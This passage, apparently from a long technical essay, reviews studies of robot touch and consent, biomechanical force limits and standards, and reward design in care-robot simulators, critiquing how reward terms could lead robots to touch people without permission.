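The remaining option is a threshold. Suppose the rule forbids any contact with more than a 2% chance of being unconsented. It permits a stroke of the washcloth with a 1.5% chance, and then a second stroke with the same chance. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the two is unconsented is about 3%, so the rule forbids the pair. Over 50 strokes the chance is about 53%. Huemer objects that such a rule can permit each of two acts, whether or not the other takes place, and still forbid doing both.

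For a bathing robot, the designer can apply the threshold to the whole bath, which favours asking over guessing. If the robot asks at the start which parts of the person it may wash, and has a 0.5% chance of misunderstanding the answer, all 50 strokes share that one risk. The bath then meets the threshold, as long as the person doesn't change their mind. If the robot guesses from the person's posture before each stroke, the risks can add up until the bath no longer meets the threshold.

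## Studies of people touched by robots: acceptance, pain and force limits

People sometimes let a robot touch them when they would rather it didn't. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, 56 students each lay in a hospital bed while a robot wiped their forearm. They had not known it would touch them. Afterwards, 11 agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, but all 56 then let it wipe their arm a second time.

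A robot that treated lying still as permission would have recorded 56 acceptances. Some of the 11 may have been willing anyway, but a robot couldn't have identified them by their stillness. They also had reasons to lie still that had little to do with the robot, because they had volunteered for a study and two experimenters were in the room.

### The stated purpose of a touch

The students were in four groups of 14, and the robot moved in the same way for all of them. It took about seven seconds to reach over, moved a towel-covered hand 14 cm along the forearm and back, and withdrew. The average force was 2.4 newtons. The robot told half of the students that it was cleaning them, which made the touch *instrumental*, meaning that a task required it. It told the other half that everything would be all right, and Chen and colleagues intended this touch to be *affective*, or comforting.

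Ten of the 28 students who were told the robot was touching them to comfort them would have preferred no touch, compared with one of the 28 who were told it was cleaning them. The stated purpose had a partial eta squared of 0.15, meaning it accounted for 15% of the variation in answers after excluding variation due to other factors. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.14 or more large. The analysis left out six people who had misunderstood what the robot was doing, though some patients would surely misunderstand it too.

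The wipes were physically almost identical, so a robot's reward could tell them apart only by the purpose recorded in the permission state.

Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022), in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, built on this experiment by showing videos to 163 people online. Each viewer saw a robot take a young man's temperature and, in a separate video, comfort him about his migraines. Among viewers who saw the robot touch him, the average appropriateness rating, on a scale from 1 to 9, was 7.32 for the temperature check and 4.50 for the comforting pat (partial eta squared = 0.31). Quality-of-care ratings were much closer, at 6.52 and 5.98 (partial eta squared = 0.02).

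However, the videos differed in more than purpose. Before the temperature check, the robot explained what it would do and asked the man to hold out his arm. The description of the other video includes no such request before the pat. Some viewers may have rated the pat as less appropriate because the man hadn't agreed to it, and the study can't separate this from the effect of purpose.

Viewers also rated the robot slightly warmer when it touched the man (4.52 compared with 4.15). Mazursky and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that touch can make a robot seem more trustworthy even when people find the touch inappropriate. A designer who rewards a robot for seeming warm or trustworthy may therefore reward touch that people object to.

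Online videos make it easy to compare many conditions, but the viewers were judging contact with someone else's arm. People may also misjudge how a touch would feel to them. This limitation applies to the survey of 98 adults by Madan and colleagues and to the virtual-reality study for *Mirror Skin*, in which the robot always stopped before contact.

### Whether a warning helps

Chen and colleagues also varied whether the robot spoke before or after the touch. They expected people to prefer a warning, but students who heard the robot speak first reported more arousal (partial eta squared 0.17), less positive feelings (0.09) and a stronger preference not to be touched (0.11). Only the arousal result remained significant after a correction for testing 11 measures.

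This is weaker evidence against warnings than it seems. In the comfort groups, the "warning" was the same reassurance that the other students heard afterwards, and it didn't mention touch. So for half of the students, the experiment compared only the timing of the reassurance. The robot's voice also broke a long silence, and three students wrote that it had startled them. The arm's slow approach may have been enough warning, since skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal, went up by a similar amount whether the robot began by speaking or by moving.

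When asked how to make the interaction more comfortable, 15 students suggested a warning, 11 of whom had not received one. In a later experiment, the humanoid robot Pepper touched people in a similar hospital setting. Hoffmann and Krämer (2021) report in *The persuasive power of robot touch* that people felt safer and more comfortable, and liked the robot more, when it announced the contact first.

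If a designer rewards a robot for keeping people calm, and people react as the students in Chen's study did, training would favour touching them without warning. But a person can't refuse contact that she doesn't know is coming, so the robot should tell her first, even if the announcement is mildly unpleasant. A softer voice or some earlier conversation might make the announcement less startling, but the robot still has to wait for her answer before touching her.

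### A touch that changes the answer

Hoffmann and Krämer tested whether touch makes people more likely to agree to a request. Students discussed their studies with NAO, a humanoid robot 57 cm tall. The robot patted half of them on the back of the hand at four points in the conversation. During the third pat, it asked whether they were interested in a Business English course.

Among students who gave a clear answer, 17 of the 21 in the touch group (81%) said yes, compared with 10 of the 21 in the other group (48%). The paper's figures of 63% and 37% are each group's share of all the yes answers. The effect size φ, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.35, a medium effect. If the groups were otherwise alike, the touch accounts for about seven of the 17 yes answers in the touch group. The sample is small, though, and counting the six unclear answers as refusals lowers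 the rates to 17 of 24 and 10 of 24.

Students in the touch group felt better during the conversation, but they didn't rate the robot as warmer or feel closer to it. So asking them what they thought of the robot would not have revealed that it had influenced their answers.

Hoffmann and Krämer suggest that robots could use touch to encourage people to exercise or take their medicine. But touch's effect on compliance also makes permission less reliable. Suppose a bathing robot already has its hand on a woman's arm when it asks to wash her shoulder. At the rates in this study, she would agree 81% of the time, compared with 48% without the touch, so a reward for permitted contact would teach the robot to ask while touching her.

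Nobody knows whether the effect would be this large for a request to touch someone, which is more personal than interest in a language course. Hoffmann and Krämer also cite a study in which a robot's touch made no difference to whether people agreed to donate money. Even so, as a simple precaution, the robot can ask before it makes contact and lift its hand before it asks for anything more.

No student pulled away or told the robot to stop. But the researchers had asked them to keep their hand on a box that supposedly measured skin conductance, and had deliberately not mentioned that the robot might touch them. One student said she was terrified at first because she thought the robot was broken. The analysis excluded a woman who strongly avoided touch, because her answers were so far from everyone else's. Excluding her is defensible in a study of average effects, but a bathing robot would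 need to recognise people like her.

### Letting the person take hold

In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, a team led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, asked 24 healthy adults aged 68 to 88 to walk a 10-metre path with a robot. The robot, TIAGo Pro, is a humanoid on wheels, and an experimenter steered it remotely. Each person walked once without contact and once with each of three holds. In the walks with contact, the robot offered its arm, asked the person to take hold and didn't set off until they had.

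| Condition | Median force | Average overall rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | None | 8.6 |
| Holding the robot's wrist | 9.0 N | 8.5 |
| Linking arms | 5.9 N | 7.4 |
| Resting a forearm on the robot's forearm | 14.3 N | 8.9 |

Of the three holds, people liked linking arms least, although it involved the least force, and they liked the firmest hold best. A reward that penalizes force would rank linking arms first and the firmest hold last. Participants said that resting a forearm on the robot made them feel secure, and that linking arms was uncomfortable and too rigid.

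When linking arms with the robot, many people were unsure where to put their arm, and many held their arm in position without fully touching it. For some, this may have been a polite way of declining. A robot that checked only their pose would have recorded the gesture as acceptance.

Skin conductance didn't match the ratings either. Its brief rises were larger when people linked arms with the robot (the least popular hold) or rested a forearm on it (the most popular) than when they walked without contact. The difference was significant only when the researchers used a seated baseline, and the warmth of the robot's surface may have affected the sensor. In Chen's experiment, contact raised skin conductance in every group, including the cleaning groups, where only one person objected. A robot that treated a rise in skin conductance as refusal would stop for many people who wanted it to continue.

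All 24 participants tried every hold because the study asked them to. Leven and colleagues contrast this with an earlier nursing-home study in which people could choose whether to touch the robot, and only one of four did. Four people are too few to estimate how often residents would refuse, and that robot was short, at 1.2 metres, which may have made it awkward to hold. But the contrast shows that results can depend a lot on whether researchers offer "no contact" as a choice.

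Recruitment also limits these laboratory studies, because people who dislike robots are less likely to volunteer. Leven's participants were mostly women with an existing interest in research, and all could walk unaided. A patient who needs help to wash can't avoid the robot as easily, so she may put up with more.

### How researchers measure the onset of pain

The touches in these experiments were far too gentle to hurt. To set force limits, researchers press on volunteers until it does hurt.

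In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022), Behrens, Pliske and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. To imitate pinching, an operator turned a crank that slowly pushed a small block into the skin. The volunteer pressed a switch to let the device push, and pressed it further at the first slight pain to make the block recoil. To imitate impacts, a pendulum struck the same spot repeatedly, a little faster each time, until the volunteer reported pain. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they wouldn't tense their muscles in advance.

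The pain threshold lies somewhere between the last painless pendulum blow and the first painful one, so the team used the midpoint as an estimate. For both kinds of test, they measured pressure with a metal block 14 mm square and force in blunt contact with a foam disc 30 mm across.

These volunteers had agreed to painful contact and could end it at any moment with the switch. A patient who can hold such a switch could stop a bathing robot the same way.

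### From pain thresholds to limits

For each place on the body, Behrens and colleagues fitted a curve to the spread of thresholds and calculated the force at a chosen percentile. Their formula can be written as

limit = exp[β₀ + β₁m + α ln(q/(1 − q))]

where m is the share of men in the group, q is the percentile as a fraction, and the other three numbers come from the data. For blunt pinching of the upper arm, β₀ = 3.96, β₁ = 0.40 and α = 0.32. The team set m = 0.7, for a workforce that is 70% male, and q = 0.75, to match the percentile behind the existing pressure limits for pinching. This gives exp(3.96 + 0.28 + 0.35), or about 99 newtons, and the proposed limit is 100.

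A force at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds causes at least slight pain in three-quarters of the group. Solving the formula for q shows that 100 newtons on the upper arm exceeds the pain threshold of about 68% of men and 88% of women. A care home with mostly female residents would need a limit of about 75 newtons to meet even this 75th-percentile standard for women.

The table gives some of the limits Behrens and colleagues propose. Pressure matters most for hard edges and corners, which concentrate force on a small area.

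| Place on the body | Pinching force | Pinching pressure | Impact force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 110 N | 110 N/cm² | 150 N |
| Jaw muscle | 40 N | 40 N/cm² | 70 N |
| Neck muscle (estimated) | 70 N | 60 N/cm² | 110 N |
| Breastbone | 80 N | 50 N/cm² | 110 N |
| Abdomen | 60 N | 50 N/cm² | 90 N |
| Upper arm | 100 N | 70 N/cm² | 110 N |
| Forearm muscle | 100 N | 50 N/cm² | 170 N |
| Palm | 150 N | 60 N/cm² | 330 N |

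The force of the wipe in Chen's experiment averaged less than 3% of the pinching limit for the forearm. No plausible change to the force limits would have identified the 11 people who objected to the wipe.

Two gaps in the tests affect places where a bathing robot might touch someone. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because of the nerves nearby, so the team estimated its values by multiplying those for the temple by 1.2. The team didn't test women's chest muscles, out of respect for personal boundaries, so the chest-muscle limit is based only on men.

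The volunteers were also of working age. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) notes that older people tend to feel pain at lower pressures, so these limits may be too high for many people who need help with bathing. A test that stops at the first pain also can't show how long a gentler hold stays comfortable, which matters when a robot supports someone's arm for several minutes.

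Thresholds also vary with the shape of the object. Lucas and colleagues pressed three square metal blocks of different widths against the arms and hands of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 newtons with the 7 mm block, 64 newtons with the 14 mm block and 32 newtons with the 24 mm block. The team can't yet explain why the middle size needed the most force. Behrens and colleagues used that size to set their pressure limits, so a robot with differently shaped parts could cause pain at lower forces than expected.

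Laboratories have also reached very different results. An earlier study of 100 people at the University of Mainz put the 90th percentile for the abdomen at 335 N/cm². Behrens and colleagues used the same kind of block on a control group of 11 and estimated 49 N/cm². They point out that the Mainz pressure is hard to reconcile with the force of only 36 newtons that the same researchers reported. Their results were closer to those of Park, Han and colleagues (2019), who tested 90 Korean men in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*.

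Force limits set at the onset of pain are cautious if the aim is only to prevent injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early evidence that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force at which pain begins. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), 40 men first felt pain at average forces of 24 to 107 newtons, depending on the part of the body, and could bear at most 90 to 430 newtons on average. A designer could justify a higher limit for a rare industrial accident, but hardly for a robot that bathes someone every day.

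### Two ways to protect people near a robot

Standards for industrial robots apply these limits through *power and force limiting*, a mode that allows contact between a robot and a worker but keeps the force and pressure below the limit for each body part. The machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part that can't move away, from transient contact, in which it pushes a body part that is free to move away.

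For an impact, designers can turn a force limit into a speed limit. In the simple model that Behrens and colleagues use, tissue behaves like a spring, and

peak force ≈ speed × √(moving mass × tissue stiffness)

If the abdomen has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, a robot with a moving mass of 6.5 kg stays below the proposed impact limit of 90 newtons at speeds up to about 0.35 m/s. With 16.5 kg, the maximum is about 0.22 m/s. Real tissue is more complicated, so manufacturers also need to measure the forces.

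*Speed and separation monitoring* aims to prevent contact with a moving robot. Sensors track the person's distance, and the robot slows down or stops before she can reach it. Suppose she walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while it approaches at 1 m/s, and the robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. She covers 0.64 metres in that time and the robot covers 0.25, so it must begin to stop when they are at least 0.89 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor error.

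A robot can't wash someone from that distance. Speed and separation monitoring could still protect a visitor who walks past the bed, or keep the robot away while it waits for an answer. During the bath, the robot needs force limits for the parts it may touch and something like the barrier functions described earlier for the parts it may not. Neither industrial mode has an input for permission, so power and force limiting would allow a light touch anywhere, and speed and separation monitoring would stop the robot from taking a hand that she is holding out to it.

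### Where the standards stand

The limits first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that covers 29 places on the body. Behrens and colleagues explain that its pressure limits for pinching came from the Mainz study, and its force limits for blunt contact were preliminary estimates from the literature. The specification treats any unintended contact as a hazard and doesn't allow it to go beyond the onset of pain.

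In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a revision of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. According to The Robot Report, the revision incorporates the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. The contact limits are now in the second part of ISO 10218. The revision also defines a class of small, slow robots that can exert at most 50 newtons, which is still above the 40-newton limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for pinching the jaw muscle.

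The numbers may change again. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), says that standards committees have received newer measurements, including those from the Fraunhofer institute where Behrens works, and will consider them in the next revision. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists a separate project on biomechanical thresholds, ISO/AWI 15066-1, which began in June 2025. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* names the 2016 specification as the project's predecessor.

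A bathing robot falls outside ISO 10218. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the revision, excludes medical, healthcare, service and consumer robots. The second part (ISO, 2025) excludes places where the public or non-working adults are expected to have access. A designer can borrow the limits for a care robot, but they were meant for accidental contact with workers, and a care robot touches patients deliberately.

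Standards for humanoids are less settled. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer addressed standards or ethics. Both protective modes often rely on stopping the robot, which can be dangerous when the robot walks on legs. A robot arm bolted to a table can usually stop safely, but a humanoid that loses power while leaning over a bed may fall on the person in it.

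## Simulation experiments: how penalties and constraints shape a robot's contact

Erickson and colleagues trained each Assistive Gym policy for 10 million steps, or about 278 hours of practice on simulated people. At that scale, researchers can see how changing the penalty for touching someone changes what a robot learns.

### What Assistive Gym charges for

At every step, Assistive Gym adds a reward for the task to a second reward for the person's preferences about how the robot does it. The preference part only subtracts:

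preference reward = −Σ αᵢωᵢCᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the size of the i-th of seven costs, ωᵢ is its weight, and αᵢ is 1 if the task uses that cost and 0 if it doesn't.

| Cost | Weight |
|---|---|
| Speed of the end of the robot's arm | 0.25 |
| Force away from the place where the person needs help | 0.01 |
| High force near that place (above 10 N) | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1 |
| Food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1 |
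| Force of clothing on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

These weights mean little without units, and the paper leaves the full formulas to the source code. Assistive Gym's *Creating a New Assistive Environment*, a guide to version 0.1, includes sample code that helps. The code adds up the contact forces between the robot's whole body and the person, then passes the total to the preference function along with the speed of the end of the arm. It sets gravity to 9.81, so the units must be metres, seconds and newtons. If the function uses both numbers as it receives them, the costs per step are:

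10 N push in the wrong place: 0.01 × 10 = 0.1

Arm moving at 1 m/s: 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

Moving the hand through empty air at 1 m/s therefore costs two and a half times as much as pushing on the wrong part of someone's body with 10 newtons. (The paper's own formula counts a one-armed robot's speed twice, which would double the cost of moving to 0.5. The sample code counts it once.)

A 10-newton push on the torso that lasted for all 200 steps of a bath would lower a robot's score by 20. The best of the four robots that Erickson and colleagues tested scored an average of 109 per bath when the person held still. If the push changed nothing else, that robot would keep more than 80% of its score.

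The speed penalty also has the side effect of discouraging long paths more than fast movement. An arm that moves half as fast receives half the penalty per step but needs twice as many steps, so without discounting the total is 2.5 per metre at any speed. Suppose that going around the torso adds 20 cm to the hand's path, and so 0.5 to the penalty. A forearm that brushes the torso with 2 newtons is penalised 0.02 per step, so it could brush for two and a half seconds before the detour had the lower penalty. The direct route also reaches the dirty arm sooner.

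Erickson and colleagues offered these weights as baseline preferences across six tasks, not as a model of refusal. But other researchers have built on them, and the relative penalties are odd for a robot that must respect a person's wishes. Per newton, the penalty for pressing too hard on the arm she asked the robot to wash is five times the penalty for pressing on the torso she ruled out. If each spilled particle of food counts as 1, dropping one on her carries the same penalty as a misplaced 10-newton push that lasts a second.

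The published results give average rewards and success rates but no separate figures for force, so they don't show how much misplaced contact the trained robots made. They do show that a penalty can lower the reward for bad contact without teaching the robot to avoid it. In one task, the robot had to lift a person's arm back onto the bed with a scoop. The trained policies often lifted with the thin edge of the scoop, which put high pressure on the arm, and they received a large negative reward. All four robots had average rewards between −162 and −228, and the most successful one completed the task in only 8% of trials. The policies had evidently not learned a gentler way to lift, so a heavier penalty would have lowered the reward without necessarily changing how they lifted.

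Erickson and colleagues also capped the robot's motor strength to make the robot less likely to learn policies that apply high forces. The cap is not part of the reward, so it works as a crude hard constraint.

### Paying for the right kind of contact

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds this kind of simulator to run on graphics processors, which cuts a training run of 40 million steps from roughly 8.3 hours in Assistive Gym to about 20 minutes. It also changes how preferences enter the reward. Assistive Gym only penalises bad contact, while Assistax gives a bonus when force and speed stay within the simulated person's preferred ranges (by default, 1.5–3.5 newtons and 0.06–0.14 metres per second).

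Within a range, the robot gets the full bonus. Outside it, the share is

exp[−(x − c)²/(2w²)]

where x is the measured force or speed, c is the middle of the range and w is half its width. For the default force range, c is 2.5 newtons and w is 1 newton.

| Force on the person | Share of the force bonus |
|---|---|
| 0 N | 4% |
| 1 N | 32% |
| 1.5 to 3.5 N | 100% |
| 4 N | 32% |
| 5 N | 4% |
| 10 N | Almost 0% |

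No contact and a 5-newton push earn the same bonus, because both are 2.5 newtons from the middle of the range. That makes sense while the robot is scratching an itch, since a robot that hovers above the skin is no use, but 0 newtons should be the only acceptable value for a part of the body that the person has ruled out. The bonus formula has no input for where the robot is touching, so a given force earns the same bonus in both cases.

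The task rewards also do little to discourage excess force. The scratching reward is highest at 3 newtons, and its force term is proportional to x·e^(−x), where x is the force divided by 3 newtons. The robot still receives 74% of the maximum for force at 6 newtons and 41% at 9 newtons, so the preference bonus has to provide further discouragement.

Assistax also applies a small penalty each time the robot makes a new contact after the first. A new contact begins when the force rises from below 0.1 newtons to 0.1 or more. Hinckeldey and colleagues added the penalty to discourage poking and encourage sustained contact, which is reasonable for scratching. But it can work against consent. If the robot touches someone by mistake, the term penalizes the initial touch but not keeping its hand there. If the person tells it to stop, and it lifts its hand, it is penalized again when she lets it continue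 and it touches her. Over a bath with several pauses, a robot that never lifted its hand would score better on this term than one that respected every pause.

### What a robot keeps if it ignores every preference

Hinckeldey and colleagues give the bonuses a fixed budget, which they describe as 40 to 50% of the maximum attainable reward per step. They also publish upper bounds on the total reward with and without preferences. Dividing the bound without preferences by the bound with them gives the share of the maximum reward that a robot would earn if it did the task perfectly but received no bonus.

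| Task | Maximum from the task | Maximum with preferences | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratching | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Bed bathing | 1,156 | 2,312 | 50% |
| Lifting an arm | 11,280 | 15,792 | 71% |
| Feeding | 4,700 | 6,580 | 71% |
| Tooth brushing | 3,140 | 4,396 | 71% |

So the stated budget fits the first two tasks, but in the other three the preferences make up only 29% of the total, though they equal 40% of the task reward, which may be what the description means. No real policy reaches these bounds. A robot that ignored preferences would still earn some bonus, since an ordinary wiping stroke may fall within both ranges.

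Half the reward is a strong incentive, and it probably shapes behaviour well when the person's preferences and the task are compatible. But the two can conflict. If a robot can feed someone only by moving faster than she likes, it will do so when feeding her earns more reward than the speed bonus, as it often will in this design. A hard constraint on speed would prevent this.

After scaling scores to a common range, Hinckeldey and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how well their training algorithms performed with and without preference rewards, so adding preferences apparently didn't make the tasks much harder to learn. But a combined score can hide which preferences the robot failed to meet.

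### Preferences that differ from person to person

The simplest way to adapt a robot to different people is to adjust a single setting. In *Adaptive Robot Behavior Based on Human Comfort Using Reinforcement Learning*, Gonzalez-Santocildes, Vazquez and Eguiluz (2024) simulated an arm that picks up a ball and places it on a table while a person walks nearby. They varied the person's comfort level from 1 (uneasy) to 10 (at ease) and trained a policy for each level. The level sets the distance at which a penalty for closeness turns into a reward.

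Over 100 trials per level, the robot's average distance from the person fell by about 25% between the lowest level and the highest, and the number of steps it needed fell by about 12%. With these figures, someone could decide whether the extra distance is worth the extra time. But neighbouring levels were sometimes hard to tell apart, so the ten settings did not produce ten clearly different behaviours.

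(The printed reward subtracts the comfort term, although the explanation requires adding it. A robot trained on the formula as printed would earn more by coming too close, which shows how much can depend on one sign.)

Gonzalez-Santocildes and colleagues set the comfort level by hand and leave measuring it to future work. The robot never touches the person in this task, and even if it did, a comfort level that is a single number couldn't represent permission for each body part.

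The problem is harder when the robot doesn't know what the person prefers. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) gave simulated users in Assistive Gym different weights for spills, misplaced force and high force, and hid those weights from the robot. The listed weights on misplaced force range from 0.001 to 0.1. With force in newtons, as before, the same 10-newton push would incur a penalty of 0.01 per step for one user and 1 for another.

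The robot learns with PPO, an ordinary training algorithm, plus two additions. One predicts how the person will move over the next few steps. The other estimates the person's preference weights from past attempts, and the robot adds the estimated preference reward to its task reward.

In a feeding task, averaged over several kinds of user, plain PPO succeeded in 98.8% of attempts and the new method in 100%. But the new method cut the average penalty for misplaced force from 1.42 to 0.47, and the penalty for high force by more than 90%. (The paper gives two figures for plain PPO's high-force penalty, 4.6 and 18.6, but the new method's 0.3 is far below both.) Success rate is therefore a poor measure of how a robot touches someone during a task. In bed bathing, the new method succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 15% for PPO, and again cut the misplaced-force penalty by about two-thirds.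 Gentler contact did not reduce task success, at least in these simulations.

This robot's training order is less reassuring. Qin and colleagues put task completion first, and the estimated preferences affect the robot's reward only after it reaches a certain success rate. In a simulator, this is a sensible way to keep the robot from abandoning the task early in training, much like starting with a low penalty and raising it. But it gives completing the task priority over those preferences, whereas a hard constraint would put them first.

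The method also works without asking the person anything, which Qin and colleagues present as an advantage. That claim is reasonable for spills and speed, where a wrong guess does little harm, but not for contact that needs permission.

Assistax provides evidence that telling a robot what people prefer doesn't solve this problem. Its robot receives the person's preferred ranges and weights as seven numbers. Hinckeldey and colleagues trained the robot with five simulated partners and tested it with 625 others. Its performance dropped significantly, and almost all of the drop came from the preference part of the reward. The robot received the correct numbers for the new partners but hadn't learned how to use unfamiliar ones.

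The team made this test deliberately hard by training with the five partners who cared most about speed. When it trained with more partners, or picked them at random, the gap shrank a lot. A robot that uses a permission state would probably need the same variety in training. If a person may permit or refuse contact with each of ten body parts, there are 1,024 combinations, and a robot that practised on only a few might handle a new one badly even with a perfect record of it.

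### Training with a limit instead of a price

All the simulated care robots above learn from weighted sums. The best-known tests of constrained training use simulations without patients. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym, in which simple simulated robots move to goals, press buttons and push boxes among hazards. A robot incurs a cost, separate from its reward, when it enters a hazardous area or hits something it should avoid. The team compared algorithms that ignored the cost with algorithms that tried to keep it below 25 per 1,000-step attempt.

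The algorithms that ignored the cost earned high rewards but far exceeded the limit. Versions with a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable penalty weight described earlier, kept the cost close to the limit but earned noticeably less reward. Constrained policy optimization, a more elaborate method, was worse at meeting the limit than the multiplier versions. In theory, it should nearly satisfy the constraint at every update, but approximations in the practical algorithm weakened that guarantee.

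Safety Gym compares a limit with no safety term, so it doesn't show that a limit beats a well-chosen fixed penalty. But if fixed weights don't carry over between tasks, as Tessler and colleagues found, a bathing robot that also dresses and feeds people would need several weights.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to much larger models. *SafeVLA* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, to find and fetch objects in simulated homes. It assigns costs to unsafe events, such as collisions and disturbing fragile objects, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a limit on those costs. Compared with the strongest earlier method, it reduced the total cost by about 84% and raised the success rate by about 4%.

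Safety Gym's robots gave up reward to meet their limit, but this model didn't have to, which is encouraging. One possible reason is that a robot that bumps into furniture also tends to fail at fetching things, so avoiding collisions helps with the task. Avoiding refused contact could instead hinder the task, because leaning on someone's torso may be the quickest way to wash her arm. About a sixth of the cost also remained, which may be tolerable for a scratched table, but a person who has refused contact asked for none. The homes also contain no people, so the result is only about collisions with objects.

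### What simulated bodies leave out

In Assistive Gym, some simulated patients have a tremor that swings a joint back and forth by up to 20 degrees, and others have weak muscles or a limited range of motion. The tremor doesn't depend on what the robot does, but a flinch is a response to the robot. A flinch can turn a permitted touch on the arm into an unpermitted one on the chest within a fraction of a second. It is also useful information. *Reinforcement learning for robotic assisted tasks*, a project on simulated bed bathing, mentions a device called the Wouse, which detects wincing from movements of the skin near the eye, but a robot can't learn to respond to wincing if its simulated patients never wince.

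Simulated people are also unusually cooperative. Erickson and colleagues trained some of them alongside the robot and gave both the same reward. The best bed-bathing robot's success rate was 81% with these partners, compared with 24% for the best robot when the person held still. Real patients often help, for example by turning an arm so the robot can reach underneath. But the simulated person is rewarded whenever the robot cleans her. She may learn to move away from a hard push, since the penalties for force lower her reward too, but nothing in that reward represents wanting the bath to stop.

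The simulated bodies are too simple to represent some kinds of harm. Assistax uses only rigid shapes, because soft ones would slow it down too much, and it switches off collisions between parts that its designers considered unlikely to meet. If those parts do meet, they pass through each other and the robot receives no penalty. Rigid skin also misrepresents the relation between speed and force. The soft-tissue benchmark by He and colleagues improves on this.

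A subtler gap in Assistive Gym is that none of its seven cost terms penalizes the robot for forcing the simulated person's arm into a position a human arm couldn't reach. The program instead puts the arm back where it was one step earlier, which keeps the postures realistic. On a real person, forcing the arm that far could injure a shoulder.

None of these simulators includes consent as a variable. The bed-bathing project comes closest, with an experiment in which the robot must avoid a "conflicting zone" on the arm. A forbidden zone is much more like a refusal than a force penalty is. But the project describes the zone as a handicap of the user, as if it were a wound, which leaves out the possibility that a person changes their mind about being touched there.

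Adding permission would not be technically difficult. The simulator could draw a random permission state for each attempt, show it to the robot, penalize each refused contact and change the state halfway through some baths. It could then report refused contact separately from success and force. Fast simulators make it practical to repeat this over thousands of combinations. This could test whether a robot obeys a permission state, but not whether the state matches what a person wants.

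A policy that followed its contact rules perfectly in simulation could still touch a person in the wrong place when run on a real robot. Schaffer, in *Investigating Sim-to-Real Transfer and Multi-Agent Learning in Assistive Gym*, tried to move a drinking-assistance policy from the simulator to a physical PR2, a two-armed research robot. Given the same actions, the real robot's movement was not recognisable as the simulated one. Schaffer then tried sending the robot target positions for its hand and letting it compute the joint angles. This made the hand positions consistent, but the simulated and real robots could still swing their elbows in different directions. As Schaffer points out, the real robot could elbow the person in the face while its hand went exactly where the policy specified.

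## Trials with robots that touch people: handover, bathing and dressing

To take a screw from someone's open palm, a robot usually has to press its gripper against the palm. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to do this gently by including force in its reward, then tried it on 12 people. The task is a good test of a penalty on force because a rule against all contact would make it impossible.

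### A reward for a gentle grasp

The reward at each step is a weighted sum of four terms. The team set the limit for discomfort at 50 newtons of force on the hand.

| Term | Value | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 500 when the gripper reaches the object, otherwise minus its distance from the hand | 1 |
| Safety | 50 − F during contact, 0 without contact | 2 |
| Smoothness | Change in the size of the robot's step since the previous one | 1 |
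| Proximity | Step size × (gripper's distance from the hand ÷ hand's distance from the origin) | 1 |

The proximity term encourages large steps far from the hand and small ones near it. The paper describes the smoothness term as a penalty but prints it with a plus sign, which would reward jerky movement.

The paper also gives separate safety formulas for forces below and above 50 newtons, but both simplify to 50 − F. The limit therefore has no effect on the robot's incentives, since going from 50 to 51 newtons lowers its reward as much as going from 5 to 6.

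Mulkana and colleagues trained versions with different weights in simulation and counted the attempts that exceeded 50 newtons. With the reach term alone, 52% did. Adding the safety term with a weight of 1 cut this to 13%, and the final version reached 0.2%. The final version has a heavier safety weight and two extra terms, and they attribute the improvement to the combination. But if the program measures steps in metres, the two extra terms contribute only hundredths of a point per step, while each newton subtracts two points. The code may scale the terms differently, or the results may vary a lot between training runs.

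### Why a bonus of 500 did not make the robot rough

When the robot grasps the object, the reach and safety terms add up to

500 + 2(50 − F) = 600 − 2F

which is positive for any force below 300 newtons. That is twice the pinching limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for the palm. A robot that could choose only between a 290-newton grasp and no grasp would do better to grasp.

In training, the robot had better options. The attempt ends at the grasp, so the robot collects the bonus of 500 only once, whether the grasp is gentle or rough. A 10-newton grasp earns 580 in total and a 60-newton grasp earns 480, and the difference comes entirely from the force penalty.

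The robot could still gain by hitting harder if that let it finish sooner. The discount factor is 0.99, so with a safety weight of 1, a 60-newton grasp is worth as much as a 10-newton grasp about 10 steps later. With a weight of 2, the harder grasp has to come about 19 steps sooner to be worth as much. The trained robot took half a second on average, or about 30 steps if it acts 60 times a second, so it has little room to save 19.

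The bonus would matter if the robot could not complete the task gently. Suppose the person changes her mind and closes her fingers over the screw. If the robot can get it by forcing her fingers apart with 100 newtons, it earns a reward of 400, while waiting earns almost nothing. This case never arose in the simulation because the hand was modeled as a flat plate.

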